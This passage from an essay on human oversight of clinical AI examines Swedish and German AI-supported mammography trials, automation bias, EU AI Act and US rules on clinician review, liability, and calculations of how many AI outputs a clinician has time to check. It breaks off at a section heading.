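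The second reading takes a lot of time for each extra cancer it finds. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, cite a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading. A programme therefore needs about 2,270 second readings to find one more cancer, which would take about 38 hours at one minute per reading.

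Many countries have too few breast radiologists. Gommers (2026), in *Improving Screening Mammography Interpretation*, estimates that the Dutch programme has about 30 radiologists available to double-read 4,000 examinations a day, or almost 270 readings each. At a minute per reading, each radiologist would spend four and a half hours a day looking at images that are nearly all normal. Dutch screening finds cancer in about seven of every 1,000 women, and about one cancer in four is found only after a clear result. Some of those tumours were invisible on the mammogram, but visible ones are also easier to miss because cancer is so rare, a point Gommers makes by quoting Jeremy Wolfe and Karla Evans.

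Adding AI as a third reader alongside two radiologists can make the radiologist shortage worse. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, which Gommers reviews, it increased cancer detection by nearly 7 percent but also increased consensus discussions by 46 percent. To save time, a programme has to remove some of the radiologists' readings.

### How the Swedish trial assigned readers

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women at four Swedish sites to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. In the AI group, software called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that each score covered about a tenth of examinations.

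1. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone.
2. The radiologist saw the score, read the images, and then turned on the AI's marks around suspicious areas. The software offered marks only for scores of 8 to 10, to limit distraction and false alarms.
3. The software flagged the riskiest 1 percent of examinations. Radiologists had instructions to recall these women unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

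Radiologists still made the decision, and they recalled only 38.9 percent of the women in the riskiest group.

The table combines results from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) with the final follow-up from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Interval cancers are those diagnosed after a clear result, either between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The interval cancer counts in the table are calculated from the published rates.

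| | AI-supported screening | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings, including consensus meetings | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group found 29 percent more cancers with 44.2 percent fewer readings. The trial did not measure reading time. High-risk images probably take longer to read, but only 7.2 percent of examinations were high-risk (a score of 10), so the reduction in reading time should be similar to the reduction in readings. If a high-risk image takes 100 seconds and any other takes 40, reading time outside consensus meetings falls by about 42 percent.

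### What the interval cancers show

The trial mainly checked that fewer readings did not leave more cancers to appear later. The researchers had decided in advance to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers, which are those found between screenings. The AI group had 12 percent fewer, and the 95 percent confidence interval, from 35 percent fewer to 18 percent more, was within that limit. The result does not establish a reduction (P = 0.41), although ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports one. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not large enough to test for superiority.

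Sensitivity was 80.5 percent with AI and 73.8 percent without it, while specificity was 98.5 percent in both groups. Random assignment should have given the two groups similar numbers of cancers, yet by the end of follow-up doctors had diagnosed 420 in the AI group and 355 in the other. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Most of the extra cancers therefore probably would not have caused symptoms within two years. The next screening round might have found them, or they might never have caused harm, but detecting them raises sensitivity in either case.

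Many of the extra cancers seem to have been worth finding, because most were small invasive tumours that had not reached the lymph nodes, and the AI group had no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts. Results from the next screening round should show how many of the extra cancers were found early.

The trial tested one AI with one make of mammography machine, and 16 radiologists at a single unit read all the images. Most were experienced and read more than 5,000 examinations a year. Removing the second reading might be less safe in a programme with less experienced staff.

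### The German safety net

Germany's PRAIM study kept two radiologists for every examination and used AI to change the information they saw. In *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) analysed the screening of 461,818 women by 119 radiologists at 12 sites. The software, Vara MG, labelled 56.7 percent of examinations "normal" in the radiologist's worklist and had a "safety net" for the 1.5 percent it rated most suspicious.

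The safety net alerted the radiologist only after she had read the images and judged a highly suspicious examination to be normal. The alert showed the suspicious area, and she could then change her decision or reject the alert.

Among the 260,739 women in the AI group, the safety net worked as follows:

| Step | Examinations |
|---|---|
| AI rated the examination highly suspicious | 3,959 |
| Radiologist called it normal and saw the alert | 2,233 |
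| Radiologist changed the decision | 1,077 |
| Radiologists recalled the woman | 541 |
| Tests confirmed cancer | 204 |

The alert appeared in about one examination in 117, so a radiologist who read 270 a day would see about two. Radiologists accepted nearly half of the alerts, and one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis. The software held back alerts when the radiologist had already seen a problem, which avoided 44 percent of possible interruptions. At Michigan, by contrast, most of the correct sepsis flags were for patients doctors were already treating.

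Radiologists took a median of 99 seconds to read examinations that triggered the safety net, and 30 seconds to read those with neither a normal label nor a safety-net rating. If each alert added 69 seconds, the alerts added about 43 hours of reading, or 13 minutes per cancer. This estimate leaves out consensus meetings and further tests, and medians can understate total time. Even if the true figure were several times higher, finding cancers through alerts would take far less reading time than reading every image a second time.

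Eisemann and colleagues' claim that the 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed may be too strong, because another radiologist also read each examination and could have flagged some of them. It is also unclear how many of the 1,156 rejected alerts were correct. A woman whose radiologist wrongly rejected an alert may not receive a diagnosis until she has symptoms or attends her next screening. The researchers plan to follow these women for two to three years.

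### Radiologists chose when to use the AI

PRAIM did not randomise women. Radiologists could read each examination in the AI software or in their usual software, and they could see whether it was labelled normal before they chose. Some read the examinations labelled normal in the AI software, which could list them one after another, and then switched to their usual software for the rest. They switched because the AI software initially could not enlarge all four views together, and because consensus meetings were easier when everyone had marked the images in the same program.

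This left the AI group with more of the easy, normal images. An examination counted as AI-supported if at least one radiologist used the AI software to report it.

| | AI-supported: cancers per 1,000 | Without AI: cancers per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled normal | 0.13 (20 of 154,891) | 0.23 (25 of 107,164) |
| Not labelled normal | 15.7 (1,659 of 105,848) | 12.5 (1,177 of 93,915) |
| All examinations | 6.4 (1,679 of 260,739) | 6.0 (1,202 of 201,079) |

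The detection rate for all examinations was 8 percent higher with AI, but among examinations without a normal label, where nearly all the cancers were, it was 25 percent higher. After adjusting for the label and for which radiologists read the images, Eisemann and colleagues estimated that 6.7 cancers per 1,000 were detected with AI and 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6 percent (95 percent confidence interval 5.7 to 30.8), with no clear change in recalls.

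The adjustment accounts for the switching the researchers knew about, but radiologists may also have switched based on features the label does not capture. To check for this, the researchers ran a placebo analysis, which should show no effect if the adjustment works. It found a difference of 0.8 percent, but the confidence interval ran up to 11.6 percent, so some of the apparent benefit could still come from selection. Some of the researchers worked for Vara, which makes the software. MASAI was randomised and is stronger evidence that AI support increases detection, while PRAIM offers more detail on how radiologists respond to a late alert.

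### Whether radiologists relax on low-risk images

According to Hernström and colleagues, MASAI's risk score was meant to introduce a "beneficial bias", making radiologists less ready to recall women with low scores and more alert to cancer in those with high ones. But a radiologist who knows that an image is low risk may also look less carefully or dismiss a real cancer, and in MASAI no second radiologist would read that image.

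Sorting images by risk also makes cancer rarer in the low-risk list, so a radiologist could read that list for days without finding one. In earlier studies of the same software, 87 to 90 percent of cancers found at screening had a score of 10. If MASAI followed that pattern, screening detected cancer in about one in 13 of the women whose images two radiologists read, and in between one in 1,100 and one in 1,450 of the women with scores of 1 to 9.

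MASAI's interval cancer results suggest that any drop in radiologists' vigilance did not outweigh the benefits of the whole arrangement, but they can't show whether vigilance dropped. Kristina Lång, who led the trial, told Allegretto in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload* that her team is running the AI on the control group's images. The team can then compare how radiologists performed on low-risk images with and without the AI's score.

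PRAIM offers some indirect evidence about how carefully radiologists read images that AI had labelled normal. Their median reading time was 16 seconds. They may have relaxed, or the images may have been easier to read, and the study had no reading times without AI for comparison. They were still checking the images, since they sent about 5 percent of these examinations to a consensus meeting both with and without AI support.

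However, radiologists using AI found fewer cancers in the images labelled normal. They found 20, but would have found about 36 at the rate seen without AI. Chance could plausibly explain the gap, and so could radiologists moving doubtful images to their usual software. If less careful reading caused the whole gap, it led to about 16 missed cancers, compared with 204 found after safety-net alerts. However, only one of the two radiologists used the AI software in 59 percent of the AI group's examinations. The effect could be larger if both saw the label, or if only one person read the image.

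The radiologist Nina Kottler suggests in Knowable Magazine that hospitals monitor how often radiologists agree with the AI and speak to those who agree too often. This would not work for low-risk mammograms. A radiologist who accepted every normal label without opening the images would have missed only the 20 cancers found in 154,891 examinations, and would have agreed with the AI only slightly more often than a careful colleague.

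### Design features that spare attention

PRAIM's safety net alert appeared rarely, and only after a radiologist had judged an examination normal that the AI had classed as suspicious. It could raise a radiologist's suspicion but could not lead them to dismiss a cancer. A wrong alert could lead to an unnecessary consensus meeting or recall, but any recall required a consensus meeting first. This limits the harm from automation bias, which matters because even very experienced radiologists have been misled by wrong AI categories.

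How well a radiologist's reading protects against AI errors depends on what the radiologist sees before judging. In her thesis, Gommers tested nine radiologists on 150 mammograms, including many that the AI had scored inaccurately. They saw the AI's overall risk category immediately, and its marks either immediately or on request. On the 48 examinations where the AI was misleading, the area under the curve fell from 0.38 without AI to 0.23 with marks on request and 0.21 with immediate marks. The unaided figure was already below the 0.5 expected by chance because these cases were deliberately difficult. Delaying the marks gave no detectable protection when the category was already shown. MASAI also showed its score first, so its radiologists did not make a fully independent judgement before they saw the marks, and PRAIM's radiologists did not make one when an image carried a normal label.

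Reducing the number of readings saves more time than better alerts can, but it requires confidence that few women in the low-risk group have cancer. Eisemann and colleagues calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the examinations that the AI labelled normal. Radiologists would have had 56.7 percent fewer examinations to read, and detection would have been 16.7 percent higher than without AI, but the AI group would have missed the 20 cancers that radiologists found in those examinations. Reading each of them once, at the average of 39 seconds, takes about 1,680 hours, or 84 hours per cancer found. As a compromise, MASAI kept one reading for every woman.

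### Using the same features in emergency and ward care

An emergency department could delay its alerts in the same way. When a doctor enters a decision to send a patient home, the software could alert her only if it rates the risk as very high. If the department discharges 150 patients a day and the software flags 1 percent of them, it will interrupt doctors once or twice a day. The timing needs more care than in screening, where the patient has already gone home and the radiologist can revise a decision without awkwardness. Penda learned that an alert is harder to act on after the clinician has explained the plan. The alert should therefore come after the doctor records a decision but before she tells the patient.

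A hospital could also direct senior doctors to the riskiest patients, much as Duke's nurses choose which charts lead to a call. But MASAI saved time by removing a second reading. Where only one doctor sees each patient, there may be no second check to remove, so extra review of high-risk patients would need extra staff.

Rationing is easier when work is scheduled. Mammograms can wait in a queue while software sorts them, and Dutch women receive their results within about ten days. Programmes can also choose the reading order. In another experiment in Gommers's thesis, 13 radiologists read images arranged from low to high breast density. Median reading time fell from 27.9 to 24.3 seconds, and accuracy improved slightly. Emergency doctors can't delay a patient with chest pain to group similar cases, and a low-risk patient's condition can become dangerous within hours.

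Screening radiologists also decide only whether to recall a woman because of possible breast cancer, so a low score is relevant to their whole task. In an emergency department, a patient with a low sepsis score may still be having a heart attack. Using the score to reduce her overall review could take attention away from a condition the software never assessed.

Breast screening also has better information about its mistakes than hospital wards do. Biopsies confirm or rule out cancer in suspicious cases, and cancer registries record many of the cancers that screening missed. Wards often have no comparable way to check, particularly when early treatment hides whether a patient would have developed sepsis. A threshold that worked on old records can fail in a new setting. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) reports that when Google's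 mammography AI ran on live cases at 12 British sites, its inputs or scores had shifted enough that the threshold needed resetting. A ward that reduced review for low-scoring patients would need to detect such a shift without a cancer registry, and before any patients missed a review they needed.

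## What the rules assume about the supervising clinician

Breast screening programmes can calculate how many radiologists to employ before inviting anyone, because the number of readings per mammogram is set in advance. The EU AI Act does not specify how many human reviews other clinical AI needs. It requires a person who is able to oversee the software, but largely leaves the hospital to ensure that person has enough time to do so.

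### The EU AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest duties on high-risk systems. Medical AI is high-risk if it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and if the EU's device rules require an independent body to assess it. The law firm Taylor Wessing writes that this covers the vast majority of AI-enabled devices, including those for diagnostic imaging and decision support. Functions that only add convenience or efficiency can be excluded if their failure would not endanger health.

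These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, a law that amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them for medical devices by a year, to 2 August 2028. Stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services must comply from 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The EU's Medical Device Regulation already applies, but it has no specific requirement for human oversight, as *The AI Act and the MDR post-market requirements for semiautonomous AI SaMD* notes. It calls for safety mechanisms, which could imply a way to override the software, but it doesn't define what an overseer has to do.

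Article 14 of the AI Act concerns the design of the system. Under the July 2026 text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the provider, usually the manufacturer, must enable overseers to do five things, "as appropriate and proportionate". The first column of this table comes from the Act, and the second is an interpretation of what each duty would require in a hospital.

| What Article 14 says overseers must be able to do | What it would take on a shift |
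|---|---|
| Understand the system's capacities and limits, and detect anomalies | Current accuracy figures and feedback on past cases |
| Remain aware of automation bias | Training, which has given little protection on its own |
| Interpret the output correctly | Time to look at the scan, chart or recording behind it |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Time to form a separate view and record the reasons |
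| Intervene or stop the system | Authority over the service, as when Michigan paused its sepsis alerts |

Article 26 covers the deployer, which here means the hospital or clinic. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if they have reason to think it presents a risk. But they remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the oversight measures.

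Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 explicitly requires anyone to show that the overseer has time to check, but a regulator could argue that the duty is implied. Article 14 requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and that oversight measures suit the context of use and address "reasonably foreseeable misuse". It is easy to foresee a doctor accepting output unread at the end of a long shift. "Necessary support" in Article 26 could also include protected time. A hospital could answer that the Act leaves staffing to the deployer, and the text gives no figure that would settle the dispute.

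The manufacturer could set a minimum review time in the instructions for use, which hospitals have to follow. If the instructions required three minutes of review per alert, a hospital that allowed thirty seconds would struggle to claim it had complied. But a manufacturer has little commercial reason to set one that makes its product look slower than a competitor's.

The Act is more specific about human review for some other uses. When an organisation uses AI to identify people remotely from biometric data, at least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control. The legislators could therefore have specified how much human review a medical system needs, although a fixed number of reviewers would suit mammograms better than the varied work of a ward.

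The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias is weak because awareness doesn't reduce time pressure or a high workload, and AHRQ notes that people are particularly prone to the bias under these conditions. Evidence of compliance can also be thin. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reports that organisations often point to an organisational chart as proof that they have assigned oversight. A chart can show who is responsible for checking the AI but not how many other patients that person has.

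The European rules may change again before 2028. In December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee backed removing requirements that appear in both the AI Act and the device rules, according to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*. The committee also wanted health institutions to have rules on documentation and human oversight for high-risk devices. This is a negotiating position and not yet law.

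### Guidance in the United States

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and one of its guidance documents explains to developers when certain AI systems do not count as devices and so are not subject to FDA regulation. Price (2026), in *An Incidental Standard for Medical AI*, calls this document a powerful quasi-standard because it describes in detail how clinicians and AI should interact. The Regulatory Review quotes FDA guidance as emphasising that clinicians should receive "patient-specific information" and be able to "review the basis for each recommendation" before they decide.

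A clinician needs time as well as information for an independent review. An alert looks the same whether it is the only one that night or one of many. A developer can specify the display in advance but can't know the workload of every ward that buys the software. Lack of time matters most when a decision is urgent, because a doctor can't delay treatment to work through an explanation.

A similar argument has arisen in Europe over AI scribes. The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026) reports that some assessments have suggested a scribe may not be a medical device if it only drafts a note for the doctor to review and confirm. Authorities now seem to be moving towards treating scribes as devices, some of which would need independent assessment. Where the older view prevails, the product avoids regulation as a device because a doctor reviews the note,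 even if the doctor only skims it.

The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest organisation of US doctors, has no regulatory power over these products, but its positions influence the profession. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* describes AMA guidance that keeps physicians central and treats AI as support for their judgement. The AMA has also proposed a framework for AI in clinical settings. Knight's *Where the human-AI workflow in health care breaks down* summarises the framework's principle as being that an AI system's authority should depend on evidence, defined conditions of use and clear accountability. Those conditions could include a maximum number of outputs per clinician, but the principle would also let a developer define them only by disease and type of patient.

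Knight, who writes for CureIS Healthcare, also describes an Arizona law that took effect in July 2026. Before a health insurer refuses a claim or a request for treatment as medically unnecessary, a medical director must review the case individually, exercise independent judgement and not rely solely on a recommendation from another source. This rules out approving a batch of refusals with one click. The law would still be hard to enforce if an insurer gave one director several hundred cases a day, because each record would show a name and a time whether or not the director had read the file.

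### Whether review shifts responsibility to doctors

Toro-Tobon and his co-authors argue in *The BMJ* that keeping a clinician in the loop moves responsibility for the safety of AI from developers to doctors, who become the final guarantors of systems whose workings they cannot see. The arrangement comes from engineering, and it appeals to regulators because it appears to offer safety without slowing the introduction of useful products. The World Health Organization also recommends it.

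The best argument for this view is that the doctor may be unable to fix the software's faults. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* (2026) notes that an endoscopist may be unable to inspect the training data, alter an update or detect that the software's inputs have drifted. The developer can inspect the training data and alter updates, and the developer and hospital together have the data needed to detect drift. If the doctor who signs takes the blame, the organisations that could prevent the next error have less reason to do so. The device rules add to the problem when a promise of clinician review helps a product avoid outside assessment.

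The claim is too broad as an account of European law, though. The AI Act gives providers their own duties, including designing oversight measures, and these still apply when a clinician is involved. Moving more liability to developers could also leave clinicians with more false alerts to check, because a company that feared being sued for every missed diagnosis might lower its alert threshold.

A doctor may also know things that can be learned only at the bedside, such as that a patient's blood pressure is always low or that the family has misunderstood a question. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* therefore proposes dividing the work. Developers would define the intended use, document limits and validate updates; hospitals would handle local testing, training and monitoring; and clinicians would interpret the output for the individual patient. This narrows the doctor's task,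 but she still needs time to do it.

Some of the frustration comes from groups that have themselves endorsed clinician review, such as Medical Protection, an organisation that defends doctors. It acknowledges that most current frameworks, including its own, rely on a clinician to supervise, validate and sign off AI output. A viewpoint in *The Lancet* by Rawan Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised in HIFA's *Who's really in the loop?* (2026), argues that time pressure, automation bias and institutional constraints often reduce this oversight to cursory approval. If that is right, doctors are responsible for AI output without having the control that would justify holding them responsible.

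### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen would keep the clinician's review but make it depend on four conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises their commentary in *npj Digital Medicine*. Earlier cases show how each condition can fail:

- Knowledge of the system, which the physicians in the heart-sound experiment lacked once its accuracy changed.
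- Time to assess its outputs, which few doctors have for checking a scribe's note against the whole conversation.
- Authority to challenge its recommendations, which a hospital can undermine by monitoring overrides.
- Practical ability to intervene, which Penda's clinicians often lacked when the first automatic reviews arrived too late.

The AI Act covers three of these conditions fairly directly by requiring competence, authority and the ability to override or stop the system, but it does not name the other condition, time. A hospital could therefore appoint a trained overseer with full authority and a working stop button, yet schedule her so tightly that she never uses it.

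Other proposals from 2026 add some practical detail. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that institutions specify who reviews an output, when, with what information, with what power to reverse it, and how they document the review. *Beyond Automation* adds process audits and routes for escalating concerns. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* includes the ability to continue safely when the system is unavailable, which matters if staff need to switch off a faulty tool mid-shift.

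This approach is attractive because it keeps what the clinician knows about the patient while giving managers something they can verify. Van de Sande and his co-authors apply the conditions from procurement to the tool's withdrawal. Before signing a contract, a hospital can compare the time needed to check a tool's outputs with the hours it has for review, and choose a tool with fewer outputs if those hours are too few.

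But the extra hours needed to meet these conditions are expensive, and clinicians who have them may still miss many of the AI's errors. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment had unlimited time and could overrule the AI, yet they still accepted many of its wrong answers. Hospitals with the fewest staff would also struggle most to provide the time, although their patients may have the most to gain from AI.

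### Testing AI to work with little supervision

Nicholson Price doubts that better working conditions will be enough. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (2025), he argues that standards have to account for differences between clinicians and between their situations, because governance now leaves so much to the individual clinician. As long as clinicians stay in the loop, he wants hospitals to state exactly what they are there to do. He told Michigan Law that explaining a result to a patient kindly is a different job from making sure the result is accurate.

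In the longer term, he wants developers to test medical AI for use with minimal clinician oversight, including in places with little medical expertise. Experts would audit random samples after the product reached the market. His main reason is access. A tool that does an ophthalmologist's work is of little use in a town without one if an ophthalmologist must confirm every answer.

Price's case becomes stronger as AI becomes more accurate, because a reviewer can also do harm by changing correct answers. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *c* the catch rate, and *w* the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changes. After review, the share of wrong outputs is:

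errors after review = *e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*w*

Review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*, where *e* is the AI's error rate, *c* is the share of its errors the reviewer catches, and *w* is the share of its correct outputs she wrongly changes. If the AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases and she catches 60 percent of those errors, review helps only if she wrongly changes fewer than about 3.2 percent of the correct outputs. If time pressure halves her catch rate, that limit falls to about 1.6 percent. If the AI's error rate then drops to 1 percent, the limit falls to about 0.3 percent.

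There is evidence of this risk. While the heart-sound AI was still accurate, the physicians who used it did worse than the AI alone. *Why are humans still in the loop with advancing AI capabilities?* (2026) reports that on complex medical reasoning tasks, AI systems alone can outperform people with access to the same systems, but it acknowledges that these tasks don't reflect the breadth or depth of clinical practice. The formula is also limited because it counts a missed heart attack and an unnecessary blood test as one error each.

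AI can perform well in the test and badly elsewhere, which is a problem for Price. He himself cites an algorithm that detected pneumonia on X-rays at the hospital that developed it but failed at others because it had learned features of the original hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. He also notes that the racial make-up of the data was disclosed for fewer than 5 percent of the AI systems the FDA approved between 2012 and 2020. A clinic without specialists would have particular trouble noticing that its patients differed from those in the test.

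Random audits would catch some of these failures, but slowly. If 1 percent of outputs contain a serious error, a sample of 300 will include three on average. If the rate doubles, the sample will include six on average, and an auditor who raises the alarm at six or more will miss the doubling about 44 percent of the time. At three minutes per output, checking the sample takes 15 hours, compared with 500 hours for all the outputs of a service that produces 10,000 a month. But an audit finds errors after they have affected patients, whereas a clinician's review can stop some of them before they do.

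Patients may also behave differently when no clinician is involved. In an experiment by Reis and colleagues, described by Cambridge Judge Business School, people who believed they were reporting symptoms to an AI gave poorer descriptions than those who believed they were writing to a doctor. The case was fictional, and people who are actually ill might be more forthcoming. If the effect holds in practice, an AI that did well on clinicians' records would receive worse information when it worked alone. Many patients also want a person to supervise. In a World Endoscopy Organization survey cited in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, 92.3 percent of patients considered oversight by the endoscopist necessary.

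The choice between Price's approach and the four conditions therefore depends on the task. Screening offers some support for Price, because German researchers could estimate how many cancers a programme would miss if nobody read the mammograms that AI labelled normal. In the prostate case study, software similarly rules out low-risk scans and sends uncertain ones to a radiologist. Developers have no comparable answer against which to test a drafted reply to a patient with several illnesses, so removing the clinician would be much harder to justify.

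### Liability for following or rejecting the advice

A doctor who uses AI can face a malpractice claim, a lawsuit alleging that substandard care harmed the patient, whichever way she decides. HealthExec describes an analysis in *JAMA* by Price and colleagues that compares the AI's advice with the standard of care, the treatment that competent doctors would normally give. Doctors are at greater risk in two situations if the patient comes to harm:

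1. The AI recommends standard care, and the doctor rejects it in order to tailor the treatment to the patient.
2. The AI recommends non-standard treatment, and the doctor follows it.

The safest legal course is therefore to give standard care regardless of the software's advice. That protects patients from some bad recommendations, but it also discourages doctors from using the AI where it might improve on current practice. Because negligence law is conservative, Price and colleagues expected courts to accept reliance on AI as a defence for departing from standard care well before they held doctors liable for rejecting its advice.

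The distinction is less useful when the standard of care is itself a matter of judgement. The endocrinologist who thinks a thyroid nodule is a harmless cyst can defend leaving it alone, but she could also defend a biopsy if the AI had flagged the nodule as suspicious. A missed cancer is more likely to lead to a large claim than an unnecessary biopsy, so the threat of a lawsuit probably pushes her to follow the AI when it raises an alarm. If the AI reports that the nodule is harmless and she disagrees, caution would push her to overrule it. Liability can make doctors more willing to accept an AI's false alarms without making them check its output more carefully.

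EMARKETER notes that liability frameworks generally assume physicians exercise independent clinical judgement when they use AI. Time pressure makes that assumption less fair. After an error, the record will usually show that the doctor signed the note or dismissed the alert, but it may not show that she had 40 seconds for the task, or that the hospital had introduced the tool and added patients to her list in the same month. *Beyond Automation* argues that regulators should not assign responsibility simply by putting a human signature at the end of an automated process, and should consider whether the person had the competence and conditions needed to oversee it.

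A hospital could keep better evidence by recording what the AI displayed, when the clinician opened it and how many other tasks were waiting. Knight makes a similar argument for insurance decisions, where most companies can prove that someone looked at a case but far fewer can reconstruct the data, rules and recommendation the reviewer saw. Such records could protect a doctor whose employer gave her too little time, but staff might resist them because they could also expose a doctor who had plenty of time and didn't read the output.

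### How the public assigns blame

Patients decide whether to complain or sue partly based on whom they hold responsible. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested this in two experiments on how people react when medical care, not the underlying disease, injures a patient. *Public reactions to hospitals after adverse events involving AI* reports the experiments, and Cambridge Judge Business School describes them.

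In the first experiment, the injury involved an AI, a human doctor or both. Participants attributed more responsibility, and were more likely to pursue legal action, when AI was involved than when only a doctor was. This matters to hospitals because US patients file about 17,000 malpractice lawsuits a year and payouts total about $4 billion.

The second experiment varied how the doctor and the AI worked together:

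| Arrangement | What the physician does |
|---|---|
| Autonomous | Has a limited oversight role while the AI performs the main task |
| Sequential | Reviews or builds on an output that the AI has already produced |
| Interactive | Combines the AI's input with an independent assessment |

Participants held the hospital significantly less responsible under the interactive arrangement and said they would be less likely to file a complaint. The researchers suggest that hospitals may benefit from presenting AI as part of a collaborative process instead of as a separate decision-maker.

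The participants were reacting to described events, and people who say they would sue often don't. They also judged the doctor's role, not how well the doctor performed it. Judging a case before seeing the AI's answer takes longer and has given only mixed protection against wrong advice, so an arrangement that reduces blame may take more time without catching more errors.

It also gives hospitals a reason to advertise close physician involvement whether or not they staff for it. Most current arrangements, including drafted replies and AI scribes, are sequential. A hospital that described such a service as interactive but gave its doctors only enough time to sign might receive fewer complaints. If a case still reached court, the doctor would have to explain why she had not made the independent assessment the hospital had promised.

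## Designing and testing oversight for a full shift

Before a hospital promises that doctors will review an AI's output, it can work out how many outputs they have time to check. This calculation should use the busiest hour of the shift, because a plan that works on average can still fail when the department is full.

### The review budget in a peak hour

In this invented example, a doctor receives 24 AI outputs in a peak hour. A real check takes 45 seconds, so checking all of them would take 18 minutes. She has six minutes free, which is enough for eight checks. If 5 percent of outputs are wrong, the 24 contain 1.2 errors on average, and she catches 70 percent of the errors in the outputs she checks. The number she catches is:

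errors caught = *N* × *e* × *s* × *d*

*N* is the number of outputs, *e* is the share of them that are wrong, *s* is the share of errors that are in the outputs she checks, and *d* is the share of those errors that she detects and corrects. If she picks eight outputs at random, they contain a third of the errors on average, and she catches an average of 24 × 0.05 × ⅓ × 0.7 = 0.28 errors. If the eight outputs contain 80 percent of the errors, she catches an average of 0.67.

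Her catch rate across all 24 outputs is therefore 23 percent with random checks and 56 percent with well-chosen ones. It would have been 70 percent in a test that gave her time to check everything.

The table starts from random checking and changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Errors caught per hour | Errors left per hour |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.28 | 0.92 |
| She detects 90% of errors when she checks, not 70% | 0.36 | 0.84 |
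| She has nine free minutes, not six | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| A check takes 30 seconds, not 45 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| The eight checked outputs contain 80% of the errors | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| The AI is wrong in 2.5% of outputs, not 5% | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| She receives 48 outputs, not 24 | 0.28 | 2.12 |

Choosing the right outputs to check helps more than extra time, quicker checks or greater skill. If the clinician checked outputs at random, she would need more than 14 minutes to catch as many errors as she does with well-chosen checks. A more accurate AI leaves even fewer errors, but a hospital usually has to buy a different product to get one. If the number of outputs doubles, she catches the same number of errors but misses more than twice as many, so a hospital that counted only the errors caught would see no change.

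The benefit depends heavily on the 80 percent figure. If the eight outputs contain half of the errors, she catches 0.42, and if they contain a third, she does no better than if she picked eight at random. Choosing also takes time. If she glances at all 24 for five seconds each, she has four minutes left, enough for five checks. Software or another person therefore has to sort the outputs before they reach her.

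### Dropping outputs that nobody can act on

A hospital should first reduce the number of outputs that need checking. Suppose that eight of the 24 outputs call for something the hospital can't provide or has already done. The other 16 together contain 0.8 errors on average, and six minutes of random checks across all 24 would catch 0.19 of them. If the hospital drops the eight useless outputs, six minutes of random checks would catch 0.28.

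Neurorestoration staff at Jefferson Health in Philadelphia developed AI that searches the past year's MRI scans for possible neurological conditions, so that they can call patients back. Luis Taveras, the chief digital officer, says in Becker's Hospital Review's *As AI identifies more at-risk patients, health systems face a capacity challenge* that the team is too small to handle the number of findings.

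Stanford Health Care tries to calculate this demand in advance. Its chief information officer, Michael Pfeffer, says that if it wanted to introduce software that analyses heart ultrasounds, for example, it would estimate how many more cardiologists it would need. If a tool flags 2 percent of a clinic's 20,000 electrocardiograms a year, and each flag requires a heart ultrasound, the clinic will need to do 400 more ultrasounds a year. If it has room for only five more a week, or 260 a year, its waiting list will grow by 140 patients a year.

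The hospital could then raise the alert threshold, add appointments or postpone the launch. If it raises the threshold or postpones the launch, some patients with a treatable disease will go unflagged. Pfeffer thinks that if a tool is good enough, the hospital should expand the services that receive its findings before introducing it.

A hospital can also drop alerts about problems that staff have already noticed, as Germany's breast screening software did. A sepsis tool could withhold alerts for patients already on antibiotics, but it would have to identify correctly which of them are being treated for sepsis, because an antibiotic prescribed for a minor infection may not be adequate.

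### Sending checks to the riskiest outputs

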